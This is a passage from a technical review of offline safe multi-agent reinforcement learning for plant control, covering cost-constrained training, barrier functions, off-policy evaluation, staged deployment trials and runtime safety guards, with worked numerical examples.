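The researchers then degraded the data. Most methods incurred higher costs when trained on fewer episodes. Removing the episodes with high reward and low cost left a "tempting" log, in which high rewards appeared mainly alongside high costs. Policies trained on this log were usually riskier in one of the two suites tested. When the researchers relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward, several methods lost reward and violated the limits more, CPQ drastically so on some tasks.

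### Changes since the benchmark

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make the cost limit easier to train with or adjust. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the continuously changing penalty weight λ with a fixed set of candidate values. During training, a bandit algorithm tries these values repeatedly to learn which works best. Despite the word "online" in the title, the learner never interacts with the real system. The method avoids estimating each intermediate policy's cost from the log, a step in which errors can build up, and it has a convergence proof.

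Another line of work extends CDT, which *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2023. Its main advantage is that an operator can set a stricter cost target without retraining. However, Wachi and colleagues found that the costs of such policies may end up above or below the target. According to *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, these models mostly handled a single constraint and struggled when constraints differed between tasks.

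Real equipment usually has several limits, and combining their budgets can let a policy exceed one of them. Suppose a plant is allowed 10 units of cost for overheating and 10 for excess pressure. If engineers merge these into a single budget of 20, a policy can use all 20 on pressure. *CORMA* (2026) therefore gives each constraint its own budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a separate cost estimate for each constraint and allows only actions whose estimated costs fit within what remains of every budget. There may be few actions that satisfy all the limits, or none. If only high fan speeds prevent overheating and only low speeds keep the noise within its limit, no training method can satisfy both limits.

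Training under explicit safety constraints still depends on the log. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the log's limited coverage and the shift away from the recorded behaviour as reasons why high return and strict safety are hard to achieve together.

### MOSDT and a benchmark for teams

Research on multiple agents started later. In *MOSDT*, Xia and Xu (2025) present what they describe as the first algorithm designed for multi-agent offline safe reinforcement learning and the first dataset and benchmark for it, MOSDB. MOSDB has 18 tasks from three families of physics simulators.

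MOSDT builds on CDT. Each agent has a "student" network that predicts the agent's next action from its own recorded history. During training, a "teacher" network adds up all the students' features and uses the sum, along with the global state, to make better predictions. The students learn from both the log and the teacher, adjusting their actions and internal features to match the teacher's. Only the students run after deployment, so each agent acts on its own observations.

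All the students share one network. The conference slides for *MOSDT* report that this sharing mattered most with three or more agents and raised the return up to 38.4-fold compared with separate networks. Another component converts the cumulative cost into a binary signal, safe or unsafe, and attaches it to the return information. This component raised the return in 14 of the 18 tasks. Removing the teacher led to unsafe policies and worse performance in 12 tasks.

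Xia and Xu report the highest returns in 14 of 18 tasks "while ensuring complete safety", even though the competing methods could control all the agents centrally. The slides classify policies as safe or unsafe against a cumulative cost threshold of 25, so "complete safety" means that the policies met this threshold on every task, though they may still have committed violations. A binary signal also doesn't show how far an episode exceeded the threshold.

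Even with its shared network, the design may not solve the problem of the two carts in the aisle, because each student has only its own observations. The method achieves strong results on the simulated robots in MOSDB, but these results do not establish how well it would work on that problem or with logs from a working plant.

### Barrier functions

A cost budget adds up violations over an episode. A control barrier function instead aims to keep the system out of dangerous states at every step. It assigns a number h(s) to each state s and has to meet three conditions:

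- h(s) ≥ 0 in every starting state
- h(s) < 0 in every dangerous state
- h(s′) ≥ α h(s) whenever h(s) ≥ 0, where s′ is the next state and α is a constant between 0 and 1

If all three hold, the system can never become dangerous. The value of h starts at zero or above, and each step leaves it at no less than α times its previous value, so it cannot become negative.

Suppose a warehouse cart must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, and h is its distance from the wall minus 1. At 3 metres, h is 2. With α = 0.8, h must be at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 after the next step, so the cart may approach by at most 0.4 metres. If it moves the full 0.4 metres, it may approach by at most 0.32 metres in the following step, and the limit keeps shrinking as the cart gets closer. A larger α makes the cart slow down earlier. With α = 0, it could reach the 1-metre line in one step.

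The cart must also be able to obey the condition, which depends on its speed as well as its distance from the wall. A cart travelling at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it starts braking 3 metres from the wall, it will stop 1 metre away with no room to spare, so a valid barrier function would have to be zero at that point, not 2. Such a function is hard to write by hand for complicated machinery, so researchers train neural networks to represent it.

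### Guiding a diffusion model with barriers

In *Individual Control Barrier Functions-Guided Diffusion Model for Safe Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) train one barrier network for each agent. They object to learned cost functions because extrapolation error makes them hard to estimate from logged data.

The policy comes from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from examples, which here are sequences of recorded states. The trained model starts from pure noise and gradually turns it into a plausible future path with a high reward. A separate network then infers which action would take the agent from its current state to the next state on the path.

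The barrier networks influence the path during training. For each agent i, the loss is

Lᵢ = Σ max(0, δ − hᵢ(s)) + Σ max(0, δ + hᵢ(s)) + Σ max(0, δ − hᵢ(s′) + α hᵢ(s))

The first sum covers starting states, the second covers dangerous states, and the third covers steps from safe states. Each term is zero when its condition holds with a margin of δ. With δ = 0.1, a dangerous state for which the network outputs 0.3 adds 0.4 to the loss. With α = 0.8, a step on which h falls from 2 to 1.5 adds 0.1 − 1.5 + 1.6 = 0.2.

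The states in this loss come from the diffusion model, so training can reduce the loss by changing either the paths or the barrier network. The method is meant to change the paths, steering the model towards safer ones. The risk is that the barrier network may instead learn to rate a doubtful next state more highly. Guo and colleagues also relax α while the path is still noisy and tighten it as the noise disappears, because strict constraints from the start could trap the model in a poor solution.

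They tested the method on 13 datasets from simulation. Four come from the landmark task that Pan and colleagues used, in which all the agents share the cost of a collision. The other nine come from *Off-the-Grid MARL* and involve robots whose body parts are controlled by two or four agents, with a cost whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit. The baselines were OMAR and the method that adds an imitation term to the Q-value. The table gives the average reward and cost over five training runs for five of the datasets. A cost above 1 exceeds the cost limit.

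| Dataset | Imitation term: reward, cost | OMAR: reward, cost | Diffusion with barriers: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents, good log | 0.73, 2.39 | 0.34, 1.25 | 1.05, 0.44 |
| Ant, four agents, good log | 0.70, 1.95 | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.99, 0.64 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents, medium log | 0.51, 1.58 | 0.25, 1.51 | 0.43, 0.48 |
| Landmarks, expert log | 1.08, 3.30 | 1.35, 5.50 | 1.11, 0.00 |
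| Landmarks, random log | 0.23, 0.00 | 0.49, 1.50 | 0.56, 0.00 |

The new method kept its average cost within the limit on all 13 datasets, compared with six for OMAR and four for the imitation method. The new method also had the lowest or joint lowest cost on 11 datasets and the highest reward on nine. The imitation method avoided every collision on the random landmark dataset, but Guo and colleagues suspect that its agents did so by failing to reach the landmarks rather than through skill.

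The comparison is weaker evidence for barrier functions than it appears from the numbers. Neither baseline has a safety term, so neither was trained to limit costs. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of safe offline multi-agent baselines, but they do not mention MOSDT, which had appeared the year before. They also do not report results for the same diffusion model without the barriers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the barriers and how much from the model.

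### Do safe agents make a safe system?

Guo and colleagues rely on a lemma from earlier work on decentralised barrier functions that the entire system is safe whenever all agents are safe. This is true when "the system is safe" means only that every agent meets its own criterion. For example, if no robot is within 1 metre of any other, no robots in the fleet collide.

Using a separate barrier function for each agent fails for limits on shared quantities. Suppose ten cooling units may each draw up to 10 kilowatts, but their common supply can deliver only 80. If all ten draw 9 kilowatts, each is within its own limit, but together they overload the supply by 10 kilowatts. Barrier functions that each depend on only one unit's load would not detect the overload.

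Engineers can build the shared limit into the individual criteria. The simplest way is to limit each unit to 8 kilowatts. This is safe but wasteful, because a busy unit cannot use the capacity that an idle one leaves free. Alternatively, each unit's criterion can use the total load, with h = 80 minus the total. Guo and colleagues take this approach for the robots with a speed limit. No single leg determines the robot's speed, but each agent's input includes the relevant speed information. A plant using this approach would have to supply such shared measurements to every controller during operation.

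Even with the right h, the agents have to divide the permitted change among themselves. When the total load is 70 kilowatts, h is 10, so with α = 0.8 the total may rise by 2 kilowatts in the next step. If each of the ten units assumes the others will stay constant and adds 2 kilowatts, the total jumps to 90. A rule that lets each unit add at most 0.2 kilowatts prevents this, but it also slows down a unit that urgently needs more cooling while the others are steady. Two carts approaching each other have the same problem, because each may use up the whole permitted reduction in the gap.

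The lemma also assumes that each agent is certain to meet its criterion, while trained policies usually do so only with some probability. If each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of violating its criterion during an episode, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Keeping the system's risk at 1% would require each agent's risk to be about 0.1%.

### What a learned barrier cannot promise

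A barrier function guarantees safety only if its conditions hold in every relevant state. Training checks them only at the sampled states, so a loss of zero does not by itself prove that they hold in the states in between.

To extend it, engineers would need samples that are close enough together and a limit on how quickly h can change. Suppose h changes by at most 5 for each degree of change in any sensor reading, and the margin δ is 0.1. The network is then guaranteed to rate a dangerous state as dangerous only if that state lies within 0.02 degrees of a sampled dangerous state. With ten temperature sensors that each cover a range of 10 degrees, a grid that fine would need 250¹⁰ points, or about 10²⁴. A log of a million transitions would cover a negligible fraction of them.

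Operating logs make this worse because they contain few dangerous states. A written rule, such as "above 32 degrees is dangerous", can be used to label states that never occurred. But the third condition depends on how the plant behaves near that temperature, and the rule doesn't provide that information.

The method also checks the condition on paths that the diffusion model generates. If a heat exchanger has become dirty since the data was recorded, the inferred action may not produce the planned next state, so the plant can violate the condition even though the path satisfied it in training. Guo and colleagues warn that guiding paths towards high reward and low risk may push them away from the recorded data. They leave certified safety to future work and suggest combining the method with verification that accounts for sensor uncertainty, model error, and agents that act out of step. Barrier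 functions can also filter a policy's actions during operation, which a later section covers.

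## Testing a policy before it takes full control

A researcher can test a trained policy by running it in a simulator and counting its rewards and violations, but an operator who trained on logs because trial and error was too dangerous must first evaluate the policy on recorded data. Each later test then gives the policy a little more influence over the plant.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

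Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from logs produced by another policy. The classical method is importance weighting, which counts a recorded episode more heavily if the new policy is more likely than the behaviour policy to choose the recorded actions. For m episodes with returns G₁, …, Gₘ, the estimated value of the new policy is

V ≈ (1/m) (w₁G₁ + … + wₘGₘ)

The weight w of an episode is a product of probability ratios, one for each step t and agent i:

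w = ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) / βᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Here πᵢ is agent i's new policy and βᵢ is its behaviour policy. If the agents coordinated during logging, the denominator at each step has to be the probability of their joint action.

Suppose one cooling unit chooses once per episode to run high or low. In the log it ran high 20% of the time, for a reward of 5, and low 80% of the time, for a reward of 1, so the log averages 1.8. The new policy would run high 80% of the time. Each high episode therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each low episode a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted average is 0.2 × 4 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 4.2, which is the average reward the new policy would earn.

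This method works only if the behaviour policy sometimes took every action that the new policy might take, so it can't evaluate a policy that might close a valve that a fixed rule always opened. It also needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which logs of human operators don't include. Engineers can estimate them from the log, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. In experiments with known behaviour policies, *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) found that estimated probabilities gave smaller errors than the true ones. But if the operator was reacting to a noise that no sensor recorded, the estimates will be wrong for the hours when the noise occurred, which are the most important ones.

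### Why the weights break down with many agents

Suppose each agent chose between two actions with equal probability during logging, and the new policy picks one of them 60% of the time. The ratio of new to old probability for that action is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If ten agents all take their favoured action for twenty steps, the episode's weight is the product of 200 such ratios, 1.2²⁰⁰ or about 7 × 10¹⁵, which would outweigh everything else in the log.

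A real log would almost certainly contain no such episode. The ratio for the other action is 0.8, so an episode with equal numbers of both actions has a weight of 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 0.017. Most episodes therefore have almost no effect on the estimate, which depends on a few with large weights. By a standard approximation, one episode run under the new policy provides as much information as about 2.2 logged episodes with one agent, 2,550 with ten agents and 10¹⁷ with fifty.

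The weights become unstable as the product covers more steps or more agents. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) describes an error that grows exponentially with the number of steps, and *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a variance that grows exponentially with the number of agents. A common refinement weights each reward only by the ratios up to that moment, since later actions cannot affect it. This helps with early rewards, but the last reward is still weighted by the whole product.

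Shi, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets*, studied off-policy evaluation on a simulated ride-hailing service. They divided a city into 25 areas and treated each area as an agent that decides every hour whether to subsidise drivers. In the logged data, each area had a 50% chance of offering a subsidy each hour, while the policies under test always subsidised the six to nine busiest areas. There are about 33.6 million possible joint actions, and two weeks of records cover only 336 hours, so the chance that the log contains the joint action a tested policy would take is about one in 100,000.

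Their estimator for the full joint action had a mean squared error above 1,000, or a typical error of more than 30, when the true values were between 55 and 60. To reduce the error, they assumed that an area's reward depends only on its own situation and decision and on the average over its neighbours. This is plausible for taxis, because a driver can reach only an adjacent area within one time step. It may be a poor assumption for cooling units on a shared water loop, where a change in one unit affects distant units as quickly as near ones.

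The version called doubly robust performed best in most of the simulations. It starts with a value predicted by a Q-function and adds a weighted average of that function's errors on the log. With enough data, the estimate is reliable if either the weights or the Q-function is accurate. Shi and colleagues also modelled eight areas on a real company's randomised experiment, but simulated the records because the originals were confidential.

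### Estimates from Q-values and learned models

Fitted Q evaluation avoids probability ratios. It repeats the Bellman backup on the log, but replaces the maximum with the action that the new policy would choose:

target = r + γ Q(h′, π(h′))

Once the estimates converge, the Q-values at the starting states predict the policy's return. According to *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this method removes the exponential variance but requires a function such as a neural network, and someone must choose its own settings.

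It also brings back extrapolation error. Suppose the new policy would run both cooling units on high, the joint action missing from the log in the earlier example. If the evaluation network again outputs an estimate of 10 for that action, its estimate for the preceding moment will be 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, although the true value under this policy is 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8.

Engineers can instead fit a model of the plant to the log and run the policy inside it. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* does this for several agents and proposes measuring the model's reliability by the average gap between its predictions and the true outcomes. In tests on simulated robots, the performance loss estimated inside the model followed the same trend as the true loss as the amount of data grew. But the average covers only the situations and joint actions in the log, so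 a model with a small average gap can still be badly wrong about a combination that only the new policy would try.

### Bounds on an estimate

An operator also needs to know how far off a prediction might be. Conformal prediction estimates this from past errors. Engineers set some recorded episodes aside, measure the predictor's error on each one, and find the value that 95% of the errors stay below. If that value is 2 degrees, a band of 2 degrees on either side of each new prediction should contain the real temperature about 95% of the time. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the predictor, but it does require new cases to come from the same process as the recorded ones, and installing a new policy changes that process.

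Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, corrected for this by reweighting the past errors with the same product of ratios as above. They tested the method on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks, changing only one agent's policy. Ordinary bands, which should have contained 95% of outcomes, fell short by up to 20%. The corrected bands met the 95% target while the new policy stayed fairly close to the old one. With larger changes they also fell short, but by far less than the ordinary bands. In the worst setting, the method gave infinitely wide bands, which are useless to an operator, for 6.6% of the test cases.

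In a simulated race between three cars, again with one new policy, the ordinary bands contained 93.0% of outcomes at the largest reported change, and the corrected bands contained 95.5%. These predictions reached only four time steps ahead.

Kuipers and colleagues could calculate the weights exactly because they knew both the old and new policies of the agent that changed. They cite a result for cases where the weights have to be estimated, in which coverage can fall short by up to half the average error in the weights. An average error of 0.2, for weights that average 1, would reduce a 95% guarantee to 85%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), which covers systems that run indefinitely, also finds that errors in the estimated weights weaken the guarantee when the policy changes. Replacing every controller in a plant would mean multiplying the ratios for all of them, so such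 bands are more useful when only one or two agents change.

### Choosing training settings without a trial

Offline training has many settings, such as the strength of the conservative penalty, the network size and the number of updates. Engineers normally train several policies with different settings and keep the best. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this tuning one of the biggest open problems in the field and notes that most methods rely on running the finished policy to measure its performance.

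Without test runs, a policy has to be chosen using the same log it was trained on. If that log contains no overload of the power supply, training may give a high value to a policy that causes one, and an evaluation network fitted to the log may make the same error. Choosing the policy with the highest of twenty estimates then favours policies whose faults don't appear in the log. Holding back part of the log for evaluation doesn't solve this, because that part contains no overloads either.

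Chance can also make the policy with the highest estimate look better than it is. If twenty policies are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.9 on average.

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, selecting the best policy is no easier than measuring a policy's value, even though the operator needs only to know which is best. They showed that a method that always selected correctly could also measure any policy, so it must need about as much data as measurement does. For example, the method could choose between the policy in question and one known to earn 5. If it selected the policy in question, it would next choose between that policy and one known to earn 7.5. Further comparisons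 would narrow the range until the value was clear.

In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows with A^(H−1), where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. For one cooling unit with five speeds and ten steps, this is 5⁹, or about two million episodes. For ten units, it is 5⁹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶². Realistic problems are usually easier, but any method that needs less data must rely on assumptions about the plant, the log or the candidate policies.

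Liu and colleagues also tried fitted Q evaluation on two Atari games. They trained 90 policies with CQL, varying only the penalty strength and the number of training steps. The estimated ranking of the policies barely resembled the true one, although the logs had been designed for offline learning. But an earlier study, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), ranked policies reliably, even in difficult tasks, when the researchers carefully chose the training algorithm and the way of estimating Q-values. The two results are compatible, but an operator with only a log cannot easily tell which applies.

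Some methods use a criterion other than the policy's estimated return. Liu and colleagues propose selecting by the Bellman error, the mismatch between a Q-value and its target, because engineers can tune the error estimate by ordinary cross-validation. This requires stricter conditions than evaluating the policy, but when those conditions hold, it can work with less data. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits a model to the log and chooses the model's settings by how well it is expected to predict. The paper warns that the model's value estimates will probably be inaccurate for policies trained by most other methods.

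A few live trials may help more than a better formula for choosing policies from the log. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), picking policies for live trials at random was competitive with methods that used the log to choose them. On a physical plant, each candidate would first have to pass the safety checks described below. Operators can also improve future logs by adding small random changes to safe settings, because the probabilities of those actions are then known exactly, as they were for the coin tosses in the ride-hailing study.

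### From held-out logs to a digital twin

No single test covers all the faults discussed so far, so a cautious handover goes through several stages, each with less protection than the one before.

| Stage | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on held-out logs | Extreme commands, crashes on missing readings, unfamiliar joint actions | Consequences of acting differently from the log |
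| Simulator or digital twin | Oscillation, slow overheating, coordination failures, poor responses to simulated breakdowns | Faults that depend on differences between the model and the plant |
| Shadow running | Late or missing live data, slow computation, changes since the log | The plant's response to the policy's own actions |
| Limited authority | Delays in real equipment, wrong responses to small changes | Effects that need large changes or many agents |
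| Full control | Combined effects of all the agents | Rare events and seasons that have not yet occurred |

Replay feeds recorded observations to the policy and compares its choices with those in the log. Engineers should hold out whole weeks of data rather than random records, because readings taken five minutes apart are nearly identical. They can also check how often the agents' proposed joint action has a close match in the log. If nine out of ten proposals have none, engineers should put little trust in the policy's value estimates.

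A digital twin is a simulator that engineers match to a particular plant and keep updating with the plant's measurements. Unlike replay, it lets the policy act and then respond to the results. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of a real data centre's cooling system. It combines physical equations with models fitted to data, and was calibrated against past operation. Its average errors ranged from 0.50% for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.89% for pump power, with an error of 1.86% for the power of the whole cooling plant.

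They trained controllers in this twin rather than offline, and discarded those that wasted energy or broke the temperature and humidity limits. The best remaining policy used 4.09% less energy than a conventional rule-based controller and stayed within the limits throughout. In the full design, the twin simulates each proposed action before the plant receives it, and a human expert can approve, change or reject it.

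The 4.09% saving was measured in the twin, not the physical plant. The twin's 1.86% error does not cancel this saving, because much of the error may affect both controllers equally. But the new policy consistently chose colder chilled water than the old controller. If the past data contains few examples of such settings, the twin's predictions are least certain where the two controllers differ. A policy trained in the twin may also have learned to exploit its mistakes, so testing it in the same twin is circular, as is testing a policy on the logs it was trained on. Testing it in a second simulator with different assumptions, or under altered conditions such as a dirty heat exchanger or a failed pump, would be fairer.

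Small errors can also matter more over long periods. Zhang and colleagues quote a bound for models that penalise poorly known situations. Such a model can overstate a policy's value by up to 2γRα/(1 − γ)², apart from errors in the starting conditions, where R is the largest reward per step and α is the model's largest error in predicting what happens next. With R = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 for γ = 0.9 and 198 for γ = 0.99. No policy's value can exceed 10 in the first case or 100 in the second, so the bound isn't useful for the longer horizon. Calibration measures the average error in conditions the plant has already experienced, whereas α is the largest error in any conditions.

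### Shadow running and limited authority

In shadow running, the policy receives live data and engineers record its decisions, but the existing controller stays in charge. The Nashville road-sign project, covered in a later section, ran an open-loop test of this kind. Shadow running often exposes practical faults that tests on a clean database miss. A sensor may report in different units from those in the log, a message may arrive after the decision is due, or the program may take six seconds to reach a decision that is due in five.

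With several agents, engineers should record every agent's proposed action at the same moment and check the actions together. If two carts meet in an aisle and one policy would steer left while the other would steer right, shadow running reveals the conflict without a collision.

A shadow test, in which the policy only proposes actions while the old controller runs the system, cannot show how the system reacts to the policy's own actions. Suppose a policy would slow the fans a little every five minutes because the room is at a comfortable 24 degrees. If it were in control, the room would gradually warm, and the policy might respond too late. During the shadow test, the old controller holds the room at 24 degrees, so each proposal looks harmless however long the test lasts. If a policy also uses its own past actions as inputs, engineers must give it either the old controller's actions or its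 own proposals, which were never carried out, and neither matches the history it would have in operation.

The next stage gives the policy limited authority, for example over one cooling unit, within 5% of the existing settings, and only while an operator is present. The plant now responds to the policy's actions, but the other controllers may compensate for its mistakes, making them harder to detect. If the unit running the new policy cools too little, nine units under the old controllers can make up the difference and keep the room at the right temperature. When all ten run the new policy, nothing makes up for the shortfall. Engineers should therefore monitor both the room temperature and how hard the other units are working.

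Some faults cannot appear until several agents use the new policy. For instance, if the old controllers never run more than one unit on high, a trial with one new unit cannot produce an overload that requires three units on high. Engineers can expand the trial from one new unit to two, then five, then ten, but a clean result with two does not show that five are safe. Two new units have only one pairwise interaction to test, while five have ten and ten have 45.

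Before each step, the operator should write down what would end the trial and check that the old controller can resume at once. Any retraining produces a new policy, which should start again from the replay.

### What an incident-free trial proves

A trial without violations is reassuring, but it proves less than it may seem to. Suppose violations occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean trial would have only a 5% chance:

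e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/T ≈ 3/T

For T = 2,000 hours, about the length of a cooling trial described in a later section, the bound is 3/2,000 = 0.0015 per hour, or one violation every 667 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial alone cannot rule out 13 violations a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one a year, the operator would need about 26,000 hours, or three years, without a violation. A single violation in the 2,000 hours would raise the bound to one every 422 hours.

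A trial without violations is also weak evidence that the new policy is safer than the old controller. If the old controller averaged one violation every 5,000 hours, a new policy with twice that rate would still have a 45% chance of completing a 2,000-hour trial without a violation.

The assumptions behind even these modest figures often don't hold in real plants. The violation rate is seldom constant, and a 2,000-hour trial lasts only 83 days, which is too short to cover every season. Suppose a policy causes violations only in extreme heat, with a 5% chance in each hour, and the plant has 200 such hours a year. The policy would cause about ten violations a year but none in a winter trial.

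The hours of a trial are also not independent. Weather, server load and a clogged filter can persist for days, so a thousand hours of similar conditions may be little more informative than a hundred. If conditions change about once a week, a 12-week trial amounts to 12 separate observations. If none of those weeks has a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a violation in any one week is still about 22%. The operator cannot multiply the hours by the number of agents to get a larger sample, because ten units in one building share the same heatwave.

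If an operator overrides the policy whenever the temperature approaches its limit, the record will be clean even if the policy is unsafe, so those overrides should count as events. If engineers adjust the policy during the trial, only the hours after the last change count towards the bound. Serious accidents should be much rarer than once in several years, so no practical trial is long enough to rule them out, and the case for safety must also rely on physical limits and protective equipment.

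### Learning on the live system

After offline training, the operator can let the policy keep learning from the plant under supervision, which supplies the feedback that logs lack. In the example of the two cooling units, running both on high once would return the true value of 2, and an update with a learning rate of 0.5 would lower the estimate from 10 to 6. The policy would then prefer "low, high", which has a value of 7. But this correction requires overloading the power supply once, and a neural network may need many such examples.

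Live learning can also correct for a heat exchanger that has become dirty since the data was recorded, or for partners whose behavior has changed. It can remove some hidden confounding too. A learner that varies the worn cooling unit's speed independently of its noise will learn that low speed reduces the risk.

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues describe a two-stage method of this kind for biological production processes in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). The method's developers first trained a policy on an approximate model rather than on logs, then continued training it from batch to batch so that it could adapt to the true process. The policy outperformed a controller that plans with a mathematical model because it coped better with uncertainty and errors in the model. Batch production suits this approach because engineers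 can inspect each new version of the policy before the next batch begins. A cooling plant runs continuously, so its operators would have to create such pauses by freezing the policy and testing each update before installing it.

Performance may fall before it improves, particularly after conservative training, because a poor action's estimate may be corrected before a better one's. Suppose a good action is worth 7 but has a cautious estimate of 3, and a poor action is worth 5 but has an estimate of 2. If the learner tries the poor action first and its estimate rises halfway to 5, reaching 3.5, the policy now chooses that action. The good action must be tried twice before its estimate rises above 5.

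Exploration is riskier when several agents do it at once. If each of ten agents independently tries an unusual action 5% of the time, two or more will do so in 8.6% of steps, or about 25 times a day with five-minute steps. Each agent's results are also harder to interpret because its partners are changing too. Operators can reduce both problems by letting one agent explore at a time while the others keep fixed policies.

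Before the first live update, engineers must limit exploration to actions that are safe whatever the other agents do, and make sure a person can stop the learning and restore the last approved version. They should also keep the original offline policy as a reference. If the updated policy performs worse over a comparable period, they can return to the original while they find out why.

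## Guards on the controllers while they run

Tests before the handover cover only some of the conditions a plant will meet, so operators also put guards between the policies and the equipment. A runtime guard checks a policy's proposed actions or the sensor readings, and can block, change or replace an action before it takes effect. A guard is separate from the policy, so engineers can add one to an offline-trained policy without retraining it. Operators used guards with the Nashville road signs, which the next section covers.

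### Masks and limits

The simplest guard is an action mask, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. It checks the current observation against a list of rules, such as "no fan speed below 3 when the room is above 27 degrees", and the policy takes the highest-valued action that remains. The mask protects only against dangers the rules cover. If it removes the highest-valued action, the policy may choose one whose Q-value is overestimated because the action is missing from the log. The unit also needs a default action in case the rules remove every option.

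Clipping suits continuous settings. It moves a proposed value to the nearest end of the permitted range, so a pump limited to 60 kilowatts runs at 60 when the controller commands 75. Engineers can also limit how far a setting moves in one step. Clipping needs no model of the plant, so it has few ways to fail, but it treats each setting separately. If a policy increases the flow and opens a valve wider to match, clipping only the flow leaves the valve too wide for the actual flow. Because policies that maximise a Q-value tend towards extreme settings, a clipped controller may spend most of its time at the limit, so the equipment must be able to run at that level for months.

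### Filters that make the smallest safe change

A barrier filter alters an action only as much as safety requires. Its inputs are the state s, the proposed action a, a model f that predicts the next state, and a barrier function h, which is negative in dangerous states. At each step, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − a‖² over the available actions u, subject to h(f(s, u)) ≥ α h(s)

and sends u to the equipment. If the earlier warehouse cart may move at most 0.4 metres closer to the wall, the filter leaves a proposed approach of 0.3 metres alone and cuts one of 0.7 metres to 0.4.

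The filter is reliable only if its model and sensors are accurate. If the brakes have worn since engineers fitted f, an action that passes the check may still be unsafe. The filter must also search only among actions the machine can perform. If it selects braking at 3 metres per second squared and a later clip cuts this to 1, the result no longer meets the condition.

Sometimes no action meets the safety condition. Engineers then often add a slack variable ε, which relaxes the condition to h(f(s, u)) ≥ α h(s) − ε, and penalize its use. The filter then always returns an action, though it may be a dangerous one. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty makes the filter use slack only when it cannot meet the original condition. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict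 Resolution*, identify a part of the slack that remains however large the penalty is, because robots can only decelerate so hard. They compensate with a larger safety margin.

### Shields derived from a specification

A shield starts from a formal rule, such as "no two carts ever occupy the same cell". Software combines the rule with a description of how actions change the state, and works out which actions satisfy the rule. During operation, the shield checks the current state and either gives the agents a set of safe actions to choose from or corrects unsafe choices. It fails if the rule leaves out a danger or the description is wrong.

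ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compared one central shield over all joint actions with several "factored" shields, each responsible for part of the state space. Both kept the agents safe during learning, but the factored version handled larger numbers of agents better. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that with factored shields, agents lose time waiting for coordination near the border between two shields, so it forms the shields dynamically instead of fixing their borders.

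Both designs need information from more than one agent. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) describes how to build shields for agents that cannot communicate. Each shield tracks every global situation that fits its agent's observations so far and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

In tests on small grids, agents moved at random. Two agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles collided in 73% of runs without a shield and in none with one. A cautious shield got both agents to their targets in only 5% of runs, because it often kept them where they were. A more permissive shield raised this to 93% when the agents could see two cells away. When they could see only their own cell, the permissive shield ran out of provably safe actions in 33% of runs. This rose to 41% with three agents that could see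 one cell away. A plant would need a fallback for when the shield can't find a provably safe action.

Yang and Yoshida also added the permissive shield to a policy that had learned without it, using a 3 × 3 grid. This worked about as well as training with the shield in place. The result is encouraging for policies trained on logged data, although the tested policies had learned by trial and error in the simulation.

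### Correcting actions with a model learned from the log

The guards so far depend on rules or plant models that engineers supply. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a guard on the same log as the policy. A neural network predicts the cost c(s, a) of taking action a in state s, where the cost is the plant's distance from its targets. Restrictions on the network's weights make the predicted cost convex in the action, so for any state the cost surface has a single valley. Moving downhill from the policy's proposed action therefore leads towards the lowest predicted cost.

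The correction is one such step, with an optional clip afterwards:

a ← a − η ∇c(s, a)

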